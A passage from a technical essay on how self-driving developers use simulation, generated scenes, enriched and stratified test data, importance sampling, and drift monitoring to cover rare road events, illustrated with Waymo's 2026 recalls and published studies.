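A developer can look for faults like the one in Waymo's August release by running new software through simulated scenes before it reaches the road. In the simplest method, engineers feed the new software recorded sensor data and compare its decisions with what the car did at the time. Waymo calls this open-loop simulation and considers it insufficient, because the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions".

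Suppose a vehicle cuts across three lanes of a freeway, and the new software brakes a second earlier than the recorded car did. In the replay, the car behind follows its recorded path and may drive through the braking car. The simulator would then report a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided.

In closed-loop simulation, the car behind reacts to the braking, the new software responds to that reaction, and so on. This also allows reinforcement learning, in which the software improves by trying actions and being scored on the results. The simulation can produce situations that are rare in good human driving, such as recovering from the car's own small steering errors, which Naumann and colleagues suspected of limiting their models at NVIDIA. But the result is only as realistic as the simulated drivers. If they always brake promptly, the software may learn to rely on prompt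 braking, which real drivers don't always do.

Closed-loop simulation also has to produce new sensor data, because once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, its cameras need views from positions where no camera has been. Some simulators reconstruct the street in 3D from the original images, but Waymo (2026) explains that these reconstructions break down when the new route differs too much from the recorded one. A learned world model can generate the missing views.

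### Generating an elephant

Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light). Because the original videos covered far more than driving, Waymo's model can generate scenes its fleet has never observed. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and a flooded street with floating furniture.

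Engineers can control a scene in several ways:

- With driving actions, they can take a recorded event and test what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding.
- With the scene layout, they can change the road, the traffic lights, and the positions and behaviour of other road users.
- With written prompts, they can change the weather or time of day, or request an entirely new scene.

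The World Model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that includes lidar. Waymo considers this its most realistic method because the scene comes from real footage.

Mobileye's scene generator, Genario, starts with a failure that the company's data-mining system, Meteor, has found. In Mobileye's example, the driving software gives too little importance to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. Genario uses this diagnosis and the conditions that trigger the failure to create synthetic scenes, varying the obstacles' shapes, sizes and positions, the road layout, the lighting and the weather.

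Combining ten obstacles, ten positions, five kinds of weather and four kinds of lighting produces 2,000 scenes, all of them examples of the same weakness. These scenes are useful if the software needs many varied examples to learn from, but their number is a poor measure of how many kinds of rare event the data cover.

### Does it help on real roads?

Neither Waymo nor Mobileye reports in its announcement how much the generated scenes improve performance on real rare events. To measure this, a team could train one model on its original data, a second on that data plus synthetic examples of a rare event, and a third on the original data plus an equal number of real examples. It would then test all three on real recordings of the event that were not used in training. Comparing the first two models would show whether the synthetic examples helped, and comparing the last two would show how they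 measured up to real ones.

Rare events leave few real recordings for the test. If a team has 20 real clips of an obstacle and the model handles them all correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Testing on more synthetic clips would not solve this, because a model can learn to recognise some visual flaw that the generator always adds to the obstacle, then do very well on synthetic clips and badly on the road.

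The generator is also hardest to check where engineers need it most. Waymo can compare generated lidar data for cars and cyclists with millions of real measurements, but it has no real measurements of elephants if its fleet has never encountered one. Accurate results for other large animals would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the generated elephant is accurate.

A self-driving car may need examples of unusual human behaviour more than an accurate elephant. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general vision algorithms "do a pretty good job" with strange sights, such as a person carrying a disco ball. He finds unusual human behaviour harder because the car has to reason about what people are doing. Most examples in Waymo's gallery show odd objects or extreme weather, although it also includes a reckless driver leaving the road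 and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

### Can a generator find what nobody asked for?

Using generated data to fill unknown gaps seems circular. A generator produces an event because someone requests it or because it learned the event from its own training data, so it should be better at adding variations of known cases than at finding unknown ones. Genario fits this pattern closely, because nothing would prompt it to generate people in yellow raincoats unless Meteor had found that the detector misses them.

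The objection is weaker for a generator trained on other sources. If someone asks Waymo's model only for a rainy street, it may add a person in a yellow raincoat because many appear in its training videos. This could reveal the detector's failure even though nobody had thought about clothing colour. Dashcam footage can help in the same way, since drivers record things that no engineer would have requested. A generator trained only on the detector's own dry-weather recordings would be much less likely to help.

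Simulation can also reveal unexpected failures in scenes made entirely of familiar parts. In random search, a program repeatedly picks random values for settings such as the vehicles' speeds and the moment a pedestrian steps out, then runs the driving software. If one setting in 100,000 causes a failure, 300,000 independent runs have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Adversarial search tries to find failures sooner. It scores each run by how close the car came to failing, keeps the settings that came closest, changes them slightly and tries again. This works well when settings similar to the failing ones produce near misses, but it can overlook a failure when they don't.

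Waymo concedes that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road" and says closed-loop simulation lets it discover some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them. That is plausible, but the company doesn't report how many events it has discovered this way or how many of those its cars later encountered.

A search could find a surprise like the school-bus fault because every part of the scene was familiar. A search using the August software might well have caught it if the simulated buses had triggered the same mistaken predictions and the program had checked for traffic violations. A program that checked only for collisions would have missed it, since the cars hit nobody.

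A conventional simulator, like a list of test conditions, limits a search to the details that someone has included, such as clothing colour. A world model can vary more details without anyone listing them, but the variations depend on what the model tends to generate. Engineers also have to check that a failure isn't caused by a flaw in the simulation, perhaps by staging the same event with real vehicles. An adversarial search favours the settings most likely to cause trouble, so it doesn't show how often even a genuine failure would happen on the road.

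## Should training data over-represent rare conditions when test data must not?

Enrichment means deliberately giving rare conditions a larger share of a dataset than they have in the world. Targeted searches, staging and generation all do this. Enrichment helps in training because a model can't learn much about a condition from a few examples. Testing, by contrast, is meant to estimate how often the system will fail on the road.

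Suppose fog makes up 0.1% of driving, and a perception system fails in 5% of foggy scenes and 0.01% of all others. Its true failure rate is

0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.01% ≈ 0.015%

If testers use a set with 20% fog and simply count the failures, they will get about 1%, some 67 times too high.

This error can lead a team to choose the wrong model. Suppose a second model fails in 2% of foggy scenes and 0.05% of others. On the enriched test it fails in 0.44% of scenes, less than half the first model's rate. On the road it would fail in about 0.052% of scenes, more than three times as often as the first model.

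A representative test set, in which conditions occur as often as they do in operation, has a different weakness, because it contains few rare scenes. Only about 10 of 10,000 scenes would be foggy, and the first model would have a 60% chance of handling them all. Even if it did, its failure rate in fog could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### What enrichment does for training

In Mobileye's analysis of a simple network, the number of training steps required is proportional to 1/p², where p is the rare condition's share of the data. By that rule, raising fog's share from 0.1% to 20% would cut the number of steps 40,000-fold.

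In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a deep network to control the eight cars nearest to a simulated automated vehicle and make that vehicle crash. The network made no progress when it learned from every moment of the simulated drives, but it learned to raise the crash rate once the researchers removed the 99.3% of moments that weren't safety-critical. Removing ordinary moments is an extreme form of reweighting that gives them a weight of zero. Because this network was learning to provoke crashes, the result is only suggestive for one that has to recognise pedestrians.

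Results for simpler models are less encouraging. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that rebalancing the data made logistic regression, a simple statistical model, greatly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome, without improving its ranking of patients by risk.

Collecting more rare cases adds information that rebalancing existing data does not. A thousand new fog scenes are more informative than the same ten scenes used a hundred times each. Reweighting may also do little for a deep network that can fit all its training examples, because once the loss on each example is close to zero, a larger weight hardly changes the total. New examples don't have this limitation, and adding night images improved the detection of cyclists in NVIDIA's trial.

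### How AMLAS treats balance

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. They use "balance" to refer to the number of examples of each class. Ideally the numbers would be equal, but the examples that matter most for safety are often hard to get, so they ask for enough of each class to meet the safety requirements.

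Their worked example is a road-sign detector whose developers want equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. They have too many speed-limit signs, so they leave some out, and too few signs warning of particular animals, so they merge these into one class. Merging makes the counts more even without adding any examples, but the detector can no longer tell one animal warning from another. That is acceptable only if the car should respond to all of them the same way.

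The developers also find too few scenes with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. AMLAS treats this as a completeness problem, because rain is a condition in which signs appear, not a class of sign. A shortage of foggy scenes would be one too.

Verification data, which developers must not see while building the model, need not be balanced or complete. Paterson and colleagues expect them to over-represent difficult but realistic cases. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, go further and define a good test dataset as one that exposes defects. When they added such data to tests of a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector, measured performance fell, which they took as a sign that the new data were useful.

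That is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting score doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road. Developers need such an estimate at one point in AMLAS, which suggests deriving the detector's requirements from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. They therefore have to know how many stop signs the car will encounter in that distance.

### Testing each condition separately

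A team can use an enriched test set and still estimate the real failure rate by testing each condition separately, which statisticians call stratified testing:

1. Divide driving into conditions that don't overlap, here fog and no fog.
2. Draw test scenes at random within each condition, taking extra scenes from the rare ones.
3. Measure the failure rate r in each condition.
4. Multiply each r by the condition's exposure w, its share of real driving, and add up the results.

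Suppose the team tests 2,000 foggy scenes and 8,000 others, and finds 100 failures in fog and one elsewhere. The failure rates are 5% in fog and 0.0125% elsewhere, and the weighted total is about 0.017%, close to the true 0.015%.

The estimate for fog is now accurate to within about one percentage point, but the overall estimate is still poor. One failure occurred outside fog. About 45% of the time there would be none, and the overall estimate would be 0.005%. With two, it would be 0.03%. Most failures on the road happen outside fog, and 8,000 scenes are too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000.

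To estimate the overall rate most precisely, the team should give each condition a number of scenes proportional to w√(r(1 − r)). Here that means about 2% fog, which is 20 times its natural share and a tenth of its share in the enriched set. The typical error would then be only slightly smaller, at 0.010% compared with 0.012% for a representative set. A precise overall figure needs far more scenes without fog, perhaps a million.

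The scenes within each condition must also be typical of it. If testers pick only the thickest fog, they will measure the failure rate in thick fog and wrongly apply it to thin mist. They could treat the two as separate conditions, but then they would need an exposure figure for each.

### When the exposure figures are wrong

The team might estimate exposure from a random sample of the fleet's recordings. If 10 out of 10,000 clips show fog, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 0.05% to 0.18%. Even if the team knows both conditions' failure rates exactly, the overall failure rate could then be between about 0.012% and 0.019%.

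Moving to a different place can cause a larger error. In a city where 2% of driving is in fog, the same system would fail in about 0.11% of scenes, seven times the original estimate. More testing wouldn't fix this, because the failure rates within each condition are right and only the weights are wrong. A team that has kept those rates separate only has to change the weights to recalculate the total for the new city, but a team that kept only the final 0.015% would have to start again.

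*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) does without exposure figures by measuring how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous. This measure could help compare systems when nobody knows how common the scenarios are, but it doesn't give a crash rate. In the fog example, giving the two conditions equal shares of that space would produce a failure rate of 2.5%.

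Some performance scores also change with the mix of cases, even if the model behaves the same way on each kind of case. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 80% of malignant cases and 90% of benign ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (where 1 is perfect) falls from 0.70 to 0.56 between development and deployment, although both percentages stay the same. A fog detector with the same percentages would be right in about 67% of its warnings on data with 20% fog, but in only 0.8% on the road.

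### Correcting a model trained on enriched data

A car may use a fog detector to decide when to slow down. If its developers raised fog from 0.1% to 20% of the training data, the detector will learn that fog is common and give probabilities that are too high. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem. For two classes it is simplest to write in odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p):

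corrected odds = model's odds × (true prior odds / training prior odds)

The prior odds of a class depend only on how common it is. For fog they are 0.001/0.999 in the world and 0.2/0.8 in the training data, so the correction multiplies the model's odds by the ratio of the two, about 0.004. An output of 50% has odds of 1, which become 0.004, or a probability of about 0.4%.

| Detector's output | Corrected probability of fog |
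|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 80% |

A safety engineer should not apply this correction without adjusting the rest of the system. Suppose the car slows down whenever the detector's output is above 50%. After the correction, it would slow down only if the original output was above 99.6%, and would probably miss fog that it used to catch. The original cut-off corresponds to a true probability of 0.4%, which is reasonable if missing fog is about 250 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily. An engineer who accepts that ratio can leave the outputs alone, or correct them and lower the cut-off to 0.4%, which has the same effect.

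The average share of fog can also be the wrong prior, because fog is concentrated in certain places and times. On an autumn morning in a river valley, it might appear in a third of scenes, and the correct adjustment would raise a 50% output to 67%. Using the yearly average would instead suppress the warning where the car most needs it.

When the true share is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly correcting the model's outputs on new data and averaging them. In one experiment, they trained a network on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested it on data in which one class made up 10%. The method estimated that share at 14.7% on average and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share. But the experiment tested no share below 10%, and fog is a hundred times rarer than that.

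The formula assumes that enrichment changes only how common a class is, not what it looks like. Synthetic fog can break this assumption. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested models made of many decision trees and found that the formula did not work for a common method that creates artificial examples by blending real ones. Recalibration, which uses separate data to learn how the model's outputs relate to actual frequencies, did work. It reduced the average gap between outputs and frequencies from 6.1 to 2.1 percentage points. But the recalibration data should have natural proportions, so 10,000 scenes would again include only about 10 with fog.

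Recalibration may also be better when the model is imperfect. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) points out that a similar formula, for models trained after discarding common examples, gives exact probabilities only if the model's original probabilities are exact. The correction is also inappropriate if the enriched condition isn't what the model predicts. Adding foggy images to a pedestrian detector's training data makes fog more common, but if pedestrians are as common as before, their prior odds haven't changed and need no correction.

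### Importance sampling in simulation

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual tests. If x is a test, P(x) its probability in the world and q(x) its probability in the test programme, its weight is

w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed tests' weights divided by the total number of tests. If 20% of the test scenes are foggy, each foggy scene has a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 and every other scene has a weight of 0.999/0.8 ≈ 1.25. One failure outside fog therefore counts as much as about 250 failures in fog.

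In a traffic simulator, the weights depend on how the surrounding drivers behave. If real drivers make a dangerous lane change once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulated ones make it once in 10, a crash that follows has a weight of 1/1,000. If several drivers do unlikely things, their weights multiply.

Feng and colleagues used this to estimate crash rates efficiently. They trained a second network to control when a nearby car did something dangerous and with what probability, while the other traffic behaved normally. In their basic experiment, an automated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6 million tests in normal traffic and once in 312 in the hostile traffic. After weighting, each crash in hostile traffic counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash, and the two estimates agreed. The researchers needed about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million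 to reach a precision of 30%.

Making crashes more frequent doesn't guarantee a good estimate. When the researchers trained the hostile cars differently, crashes became much more common but the weighted crash rate came out too low, probably because the cars had learned to cause some kinds of crash and rarely tried others.

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) reduce this danger by drawing a fraction α of the tests from a targeted distribution and the rest from the natural one. This caps each test's weight at 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.2, the cap is 1.25, so no single failure can dominate the estimate.

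They also derive an upper limit on the true failure rate. Ordinary limits for pass-or-fail tests don't apply because weighted results are no longer just zeros and ones. With N tests, an average weighted result Z̄, a variance V and a largest weight W, the limit at confidence 1 − β is

Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

In the fog example, with 20% fog and typical results, 10,000 tests give a 95% limit of about 0.15%, ten times the true rate. With a million tests, the limit falls to about 0.019%.

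In October 2026, members of the group behind the 2023 study published a testing programme for automated vehicles. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle, and the researchers adjust how often this happens until the simulated crashes match real crash statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), by the same team, reports 2.93 crashes per million miles for simulated human drivers, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tuned the simulation to reproduce crash statistics.

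The team then tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated one crash per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. In a separate test of basic skills, the team chose cases to cover different levels of risk and did not weight them by how often they occur on the road. Of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, 79% ended in a collision. That figure shows a serious weakness, but it doesn't measure how often Autoware would hit pedestrians in real traffic.

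Targeted simulation can also be useful without an estimate of the rate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck's driving software by adding errors to its measurements of another vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 ordinary simulations. One targeted method caused collisions in 95% of 300 runs. Another caused them in 3% of 300 runs but found more probable errors. Neither percentage is a crash rate, and the researchers assumed a distribution of sensor errors, intended as an upper limit, rather than measuring a real sensor's errors.

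### Conditions without a weight

Weighting a condition requires knowing how common it is, which is impossible if nobody has identified the condition. This problem is easy to overlook in simulation. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues note in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that their method takes the distribution of conditions as given, so all failures are "in the modeled domain by definition". The Autoware test covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, which in effect gave fog a weight of zero.

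A random sample of real driving can include conditions that nobody has listed, which is a good reason to keep a representative test set alongside the enriched one. Suppose an unidentified condition makes up 0.01% of driving and the system always fails in it. The true failure rate is then about 0.025%, but a simulator that lacks the condition will give 0.015%, however many tests the team runs. A random set of 10,000 real scenes would include one such scene on average, but would have about a 37% chance of including none.

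## How long does a dataset's coverage last?

The weights in a stratified test and the examples in a training set both describe the world at the time of recording. Dataset drift is the growing mismatch between a fixed dataset and a changing world. In September 2023, for example, Wales lowered the default speed limit from 30 to 20 mph on most streets with street lighting. Earlier recordings of careful drivers doing 30 on those streets became examples of speeding, even though the streets looked the same.

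### Five ways to lose coverage

| What changes | Example from driving | Example from medicine or rail |
|---|---|---|
| A known condition becomes more or less common | A power cut turns off thousands of traffic lights | A winter virus multiplies the pneumonia cases in a chest clinic |
| New objects or behaviours appear | A new type of scooter goes on sale | X-rays start to show a new design of implant |
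| The right response changes | Wales lowers its speed limit | Specialists redefine sepsis, as they did in 2016 |
| New sensors replace old ones | A robotaxi company moves its cameras to a new vehicle | A hospital buys a different scanner |
| The operator enlarges the operational design domain (ODD) | A robotaxi service starts using freeways | A metro operator moves an obstacle detector from a tunnel to an open-air line |

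A dataset can stop being complete even if no one changes it. New objects and a larger ODD add to W, the set of conditions that could matter. New rules make some labels wrong, and new sensors produce input that some examples no longer resemble. Both shrink D, the set of conditions that the data cover well enough.

A change in frequency doesn't change either set, but it can still cause problems. Waymo (2025) described a power cut in San Francisco during which its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day. The software already handled dark signals by treating them as four-way stops, but the cars occasionally request confirmation first. So many requests came in at once that the support system became backlogged, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion.

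Each change needs a different remedy. If fog becomes more common, a team can reweight its test results. If a new type of scooter appears, the team needs new recordings that include it. After a rule change, adding recordings may not be enough, because a model trained on 1,000 examples of the new behaviour and 100,000 of the old may still learn the old behaviour. The team then has to find the old examples and relabel or remove them.

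### Training on one period and testing on the next

Researchers can measure drift by training a model on one period and testing it on later ones. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients by risk, but the regression models increasingly overestimated the risk itself. The overestimates stayed small in a random forest and a neural network. Davis and colleagues strongly linked the problem to a change in how common acute kidney injury was, the first kind of drift in the table.

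A team that used the predicted risk to decide whom to treat would have treated more and more patients unnecessarily, and tracking only the ranking would not have revealed the problem.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of tasks in *Wild-Time*, including classifying yearbook portraits, satellite images, news stories and patient records. Performance was on average about 20% lower on later periods than on the training period, and methods designed to handle such shifts didn't close the gap. That figure can't be applied to driving, because some of the datasets span decades and portrait fashions change faster than the shape of pedestrians. Both studies also report averages, which are weak evidence of performance in rare conditions.

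### Waymo's expansion in 2026

Waymo, for example, has enlarged its operational design domain (ODD) quickly. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved new areas in November 2025, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing driverless service in four more cities and testing its sixth-generation system on another new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5 (Waymo, 2026). By October, it had opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to all riders and added nearly 250 square miles across five cities.

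Waymo told Tech Brew (2025) that it refines its software for local nuances, "which are becoming fewer with every city". But in August 2026, Emmy Martin of the New York Times reported that Waymo had issued three recalls since December, as many as in the previous 22 months (reprinted in The Star as *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). Waymo replied that its rate of edge cases was falling.

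Both accounts can be true. Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, reports that the fleet had grown fivefold. If surprises per mile halve while mileage grows fivefold, the number of surprises per month still rises to two and a half times what it was. Recalls are also a crude count of surprises, since one recall can cover a single event or a dozen.

Flooding exposed a different kind of gap. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio. Waymo could hardly have overlooked floods as a category, since its World Model announcement in February had shown a flooded street. The car detected the hazard and still responded wrongly, so more pictures of water would not necessarily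 have helped.

Waymo shrank the ODD the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when flood risk was high. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy. A month later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The Next Web reports that the flooding there began before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood alert, so an ODD limit that depended on the alert would have taken effect too late. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio in April.

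NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction: one on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, and seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so several can mishandle the same unfamiliar closure in one day. To estimate how many kinds of closure the software mishandles, it is probably better to count the three dates than the 13 cases.

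Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, and within days three more cars drove into lanes closed off by cones. California barred the company from its freeways that month (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. A second recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

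Road works and police officers directing traffic are not new, but they became more important to Waymo because its cars started meeting them at higher speeds, in more places and more often.

### How teams detect drift

A team can compare the inputs from two periods without labelling anything. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measured quantity, such as image brightness. For each brightness level, it calculates the share of clips at or below that level in each period, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. With n clips from each period, a gap larger than about

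1.36 × √(2/n)

would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed. For 10,000 clips per period the threshold is 1.9 percentage points. If fog rises from 0.1% to 0.2% of driving, it can widen the gap by at most 0.1 points, so the test will almost certainly miss it. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 points would take about 3.7 million clips from each period.

A change in the inputs may also be harmless, and the right response can change while the inputs stay the same, as in Wales. To check, the team has to label a new random sample and measure the failure rate again. Suppose the perception system in the earlier fog example starts failing in 10% of foggy scenes instead of 5%. Its overall failure rate rises from 0.015% to 0.020%, or from about 1.5 failures in 10,000 fresh scenes to about two, which is too small a difference to detect with a sample of that size.

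The rate of new kinds of event is a third signal. In the earlier example of a million clips with 400 singletons, the team could expect between 300 and 650 clips of new kinds in the next million. If it finds 1,000, either the world has changed or the fleet is recording somewhere different. But the count would not reveal one new type of scooter that appears in 20 clips, because the expected range is much wider than 20.

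Software that looks for unfamiliar images can fail to detect them. Dietterich describes an experiment with a network trained on six of the ten classes in a set of small photographs. When the researchers gave it images from the other four, most landed near the centre of its embedding space and the rest overlapped with the classes it was trained on, so a detector that looks for outliers would miss many of them. The network had learned only the features it needed to separate its six classes. Dietterich concludes that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

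### A doubling that takes years to see

Suppose a fleet meets a rare condition, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, ten times a year on average, and the true rate then doubles. Counts of rare events vary by chance, so even if the rate had stayed at ten, about one year in 20 would bring 16 or more.

If the team knows that the old rate was exactly ten cases a year, it can raise an alarm at 16. A year at the new rate of 20 has an 84% chance of reaching that number. But in practice the team has to estimate the old rate from its own records. Ten cases last year and 20 this year would only just pass a test at the 5% level, and the counts will often be closer together. Comparing one year with the next therefore detects the doubling only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the team needs about two years of records from before the change and two from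 after.

A team that monitors 1,000 conditions in this way would get up to 50 false alarms a year. If it tightens the test to allow only one false alarm a year, it needs about five years on each side. If a condition occurs once a year instead of ten times, all these periods become ten times longer.

Worsening performance is even harder to notice. If the system fails in 5% of the ten encounters a year, it fails once every two years on average. Detecting a doubling of that failure rate would take about 40 years of records before the change and 40 after.

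A larger fleet shortens the wait, because five times the mileage brings five times the encounters. The team must then compare rates per mile, or growth in the fleet will look like growth in the hazard. Counting a specific condition can also reduce the data needed, but only if the team has already named that condition. If fog rises from 0.1% to 0.2% of clips, counting foggy clips needs only about 20,000 clips from each period, compared with the 3.7 million needed for the general test.

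### Does each software update reset the evidence?

Drift affects evidence about the finished vehicle as well as its training data. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) wrote that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience, and so could every change in the environment. Koopman was answering a question about a 2016 study of how many miles of driving it takes to demonstrate safety.

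A strict reading would make the demonstration impossible. A fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to support a limit of one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At two million miles a week, that would take nearly three years. If every weekly update reset the count, the fleet would never have more than two million relevant miles, enough to support a limit of only 1.5 fatal crashes per million miles.

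Koopman's "potentially" allows for something less drastic. Suppose a fraction k of the earlier evidence still counts after each weekly update. However long the fleet drives, its useful mileage can never exceed

2 million / (1 − k)

If each update preserves 98% of the accumulated evidence (k = 0.98), the ceiling is 100 million miles. Reaching 300 million requires losing less than 0.7% of the evidence per update. Nobody knows the true value of k, and it surely varies between updates, since correcting a map label changes less than replacing the network that drives the car.

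Regression tests, which repeat old tests after a change to check that what used to work still works, can support a high value. If new software passes all of 10,000 randomly chosen recorded scenes that the old software handled, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the update has broken fewer than 0.03% of such scenes. The figure is less reliable if the developers trained on those scenes or kept adjusting the software until it passed. Such tests are meant to catch faults like the school-bus one, which a software release introduced.

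These tests address only the software part of Koopman's objection. The recorded scenes are as old as the dataset, so they can't show how the car will handle something that appeared later, and a test with an outdated label will reward the wrong behaviour. Waymo's freeway record also suggests that passing known cases may not be enough. If the company turned its 13 spring events into regression tests, those tests did not prevent the entries in October and November. The autumn closures may have looked different, or the tests may have copied the spring events too closely. The spring recall also covered only fifth-generation vehicles, while the autumn incidents also involved the sixth generation.

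### Expiry dates and review triggers

Abbaspour and colleagues include maintenance as a stage in a dataset's life, and a team could make this concrete by attaching an expiry date and a set of review triggers to each part of the data. A single date for the whole dataset would suit few of its contents, because pictures of deer age more slowly than pictures of scooters. An entry for closed freeway lanes might read:

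- Recorded in Phoenix and the Bay Area, with fifth-generation sensors.
- Review within 12 months.
- Review at once if the service enters a new state, the sensors change, a road authority changes its cones or signs, or any car enters a closed lane.
- Until the review is finished, keep off freeways with scheduled works.

The last line matters because a trigger without a consequence only produces paperwork. Waymo's freeway restrictions in April and May were this kind of consequence, but incidents on the road triggered them. A trigger tied to expansion would have required a review before the first car entered the new area.

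The team could calculate a date if it had a limit for the missing mass and an estimate of how fast it grows:

time left = (limit − current missing mass) / growth per year

Suppose the limit is 0.1%, the current estimate is 0.04%, and new kinds of event add 0.02 percentage points a year. The dataset would then last three years. Using the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.065%, cuts this to 21 months, which is the safer figure to report. The main weakness of this calculation is the growth rate, which is based on past changes. A new law or a new city can use up the whole margin in a day.

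Scheduled reviews matter most for rare conditions, because the counts may take years to reveal a change. Reviewers of these conditions also need information from outside the fleet. They can read about a new speed limit before it takes effect, look up how many scooters of a new type are on sale, or ask a city's police how they direct traffic. Dietterich argues that design is never finished and that the design process should be "kept on standby" so that it can resume when conditions change. For a dataset, that means keeping the labelling rules, the recording vehicles and the reasons behind each requirement, so that reviewers can tell which examples a change has made obsolete.

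## What limits the harm from cases nobody foresaw?

Even a team that reviews its data on schedule will meet cases that nobody expected. The car then needs defences that don't depend on having a similar example in the data. It can detect that a scene is unfamiliar, check its planned path against fixed rules, slow down or stop, and request help from a person.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how familiar each input is and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. One common score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write as

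s(x) = −min over c of [ (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ ]

Here e(x) is the network's embedding of input x, μ_c is the average embedding of the training examples in class c, and Σ describes how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. If an embedding were a single number, an input three standard deviations from the nearest class average would score −9.

The method works only if the network's representations of unfamiliar things are far from those of familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They measured AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and the detector reached 53.7%. Training had never required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, much as in the experiment Dietterich describes.

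Detectors also have settings, which engineers usually choose by trying the detector on novelties they already have. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, show how much that choice can matter. One of their detectors measures how far an image's embedding is from its nearest neighbours in the training data, and its only setting is the number of neighbours. They chose that number once with images of random noise and once with training images that they had subtly altered to mislead the network. These are the AUROC scores for a network trained on 1,000 classes of photograph:

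| Unfamiliar test images | Tuned on noise | Tuned on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 95% | 97% |
| Nature photographs (iNaturalist) | 64% | 86% |
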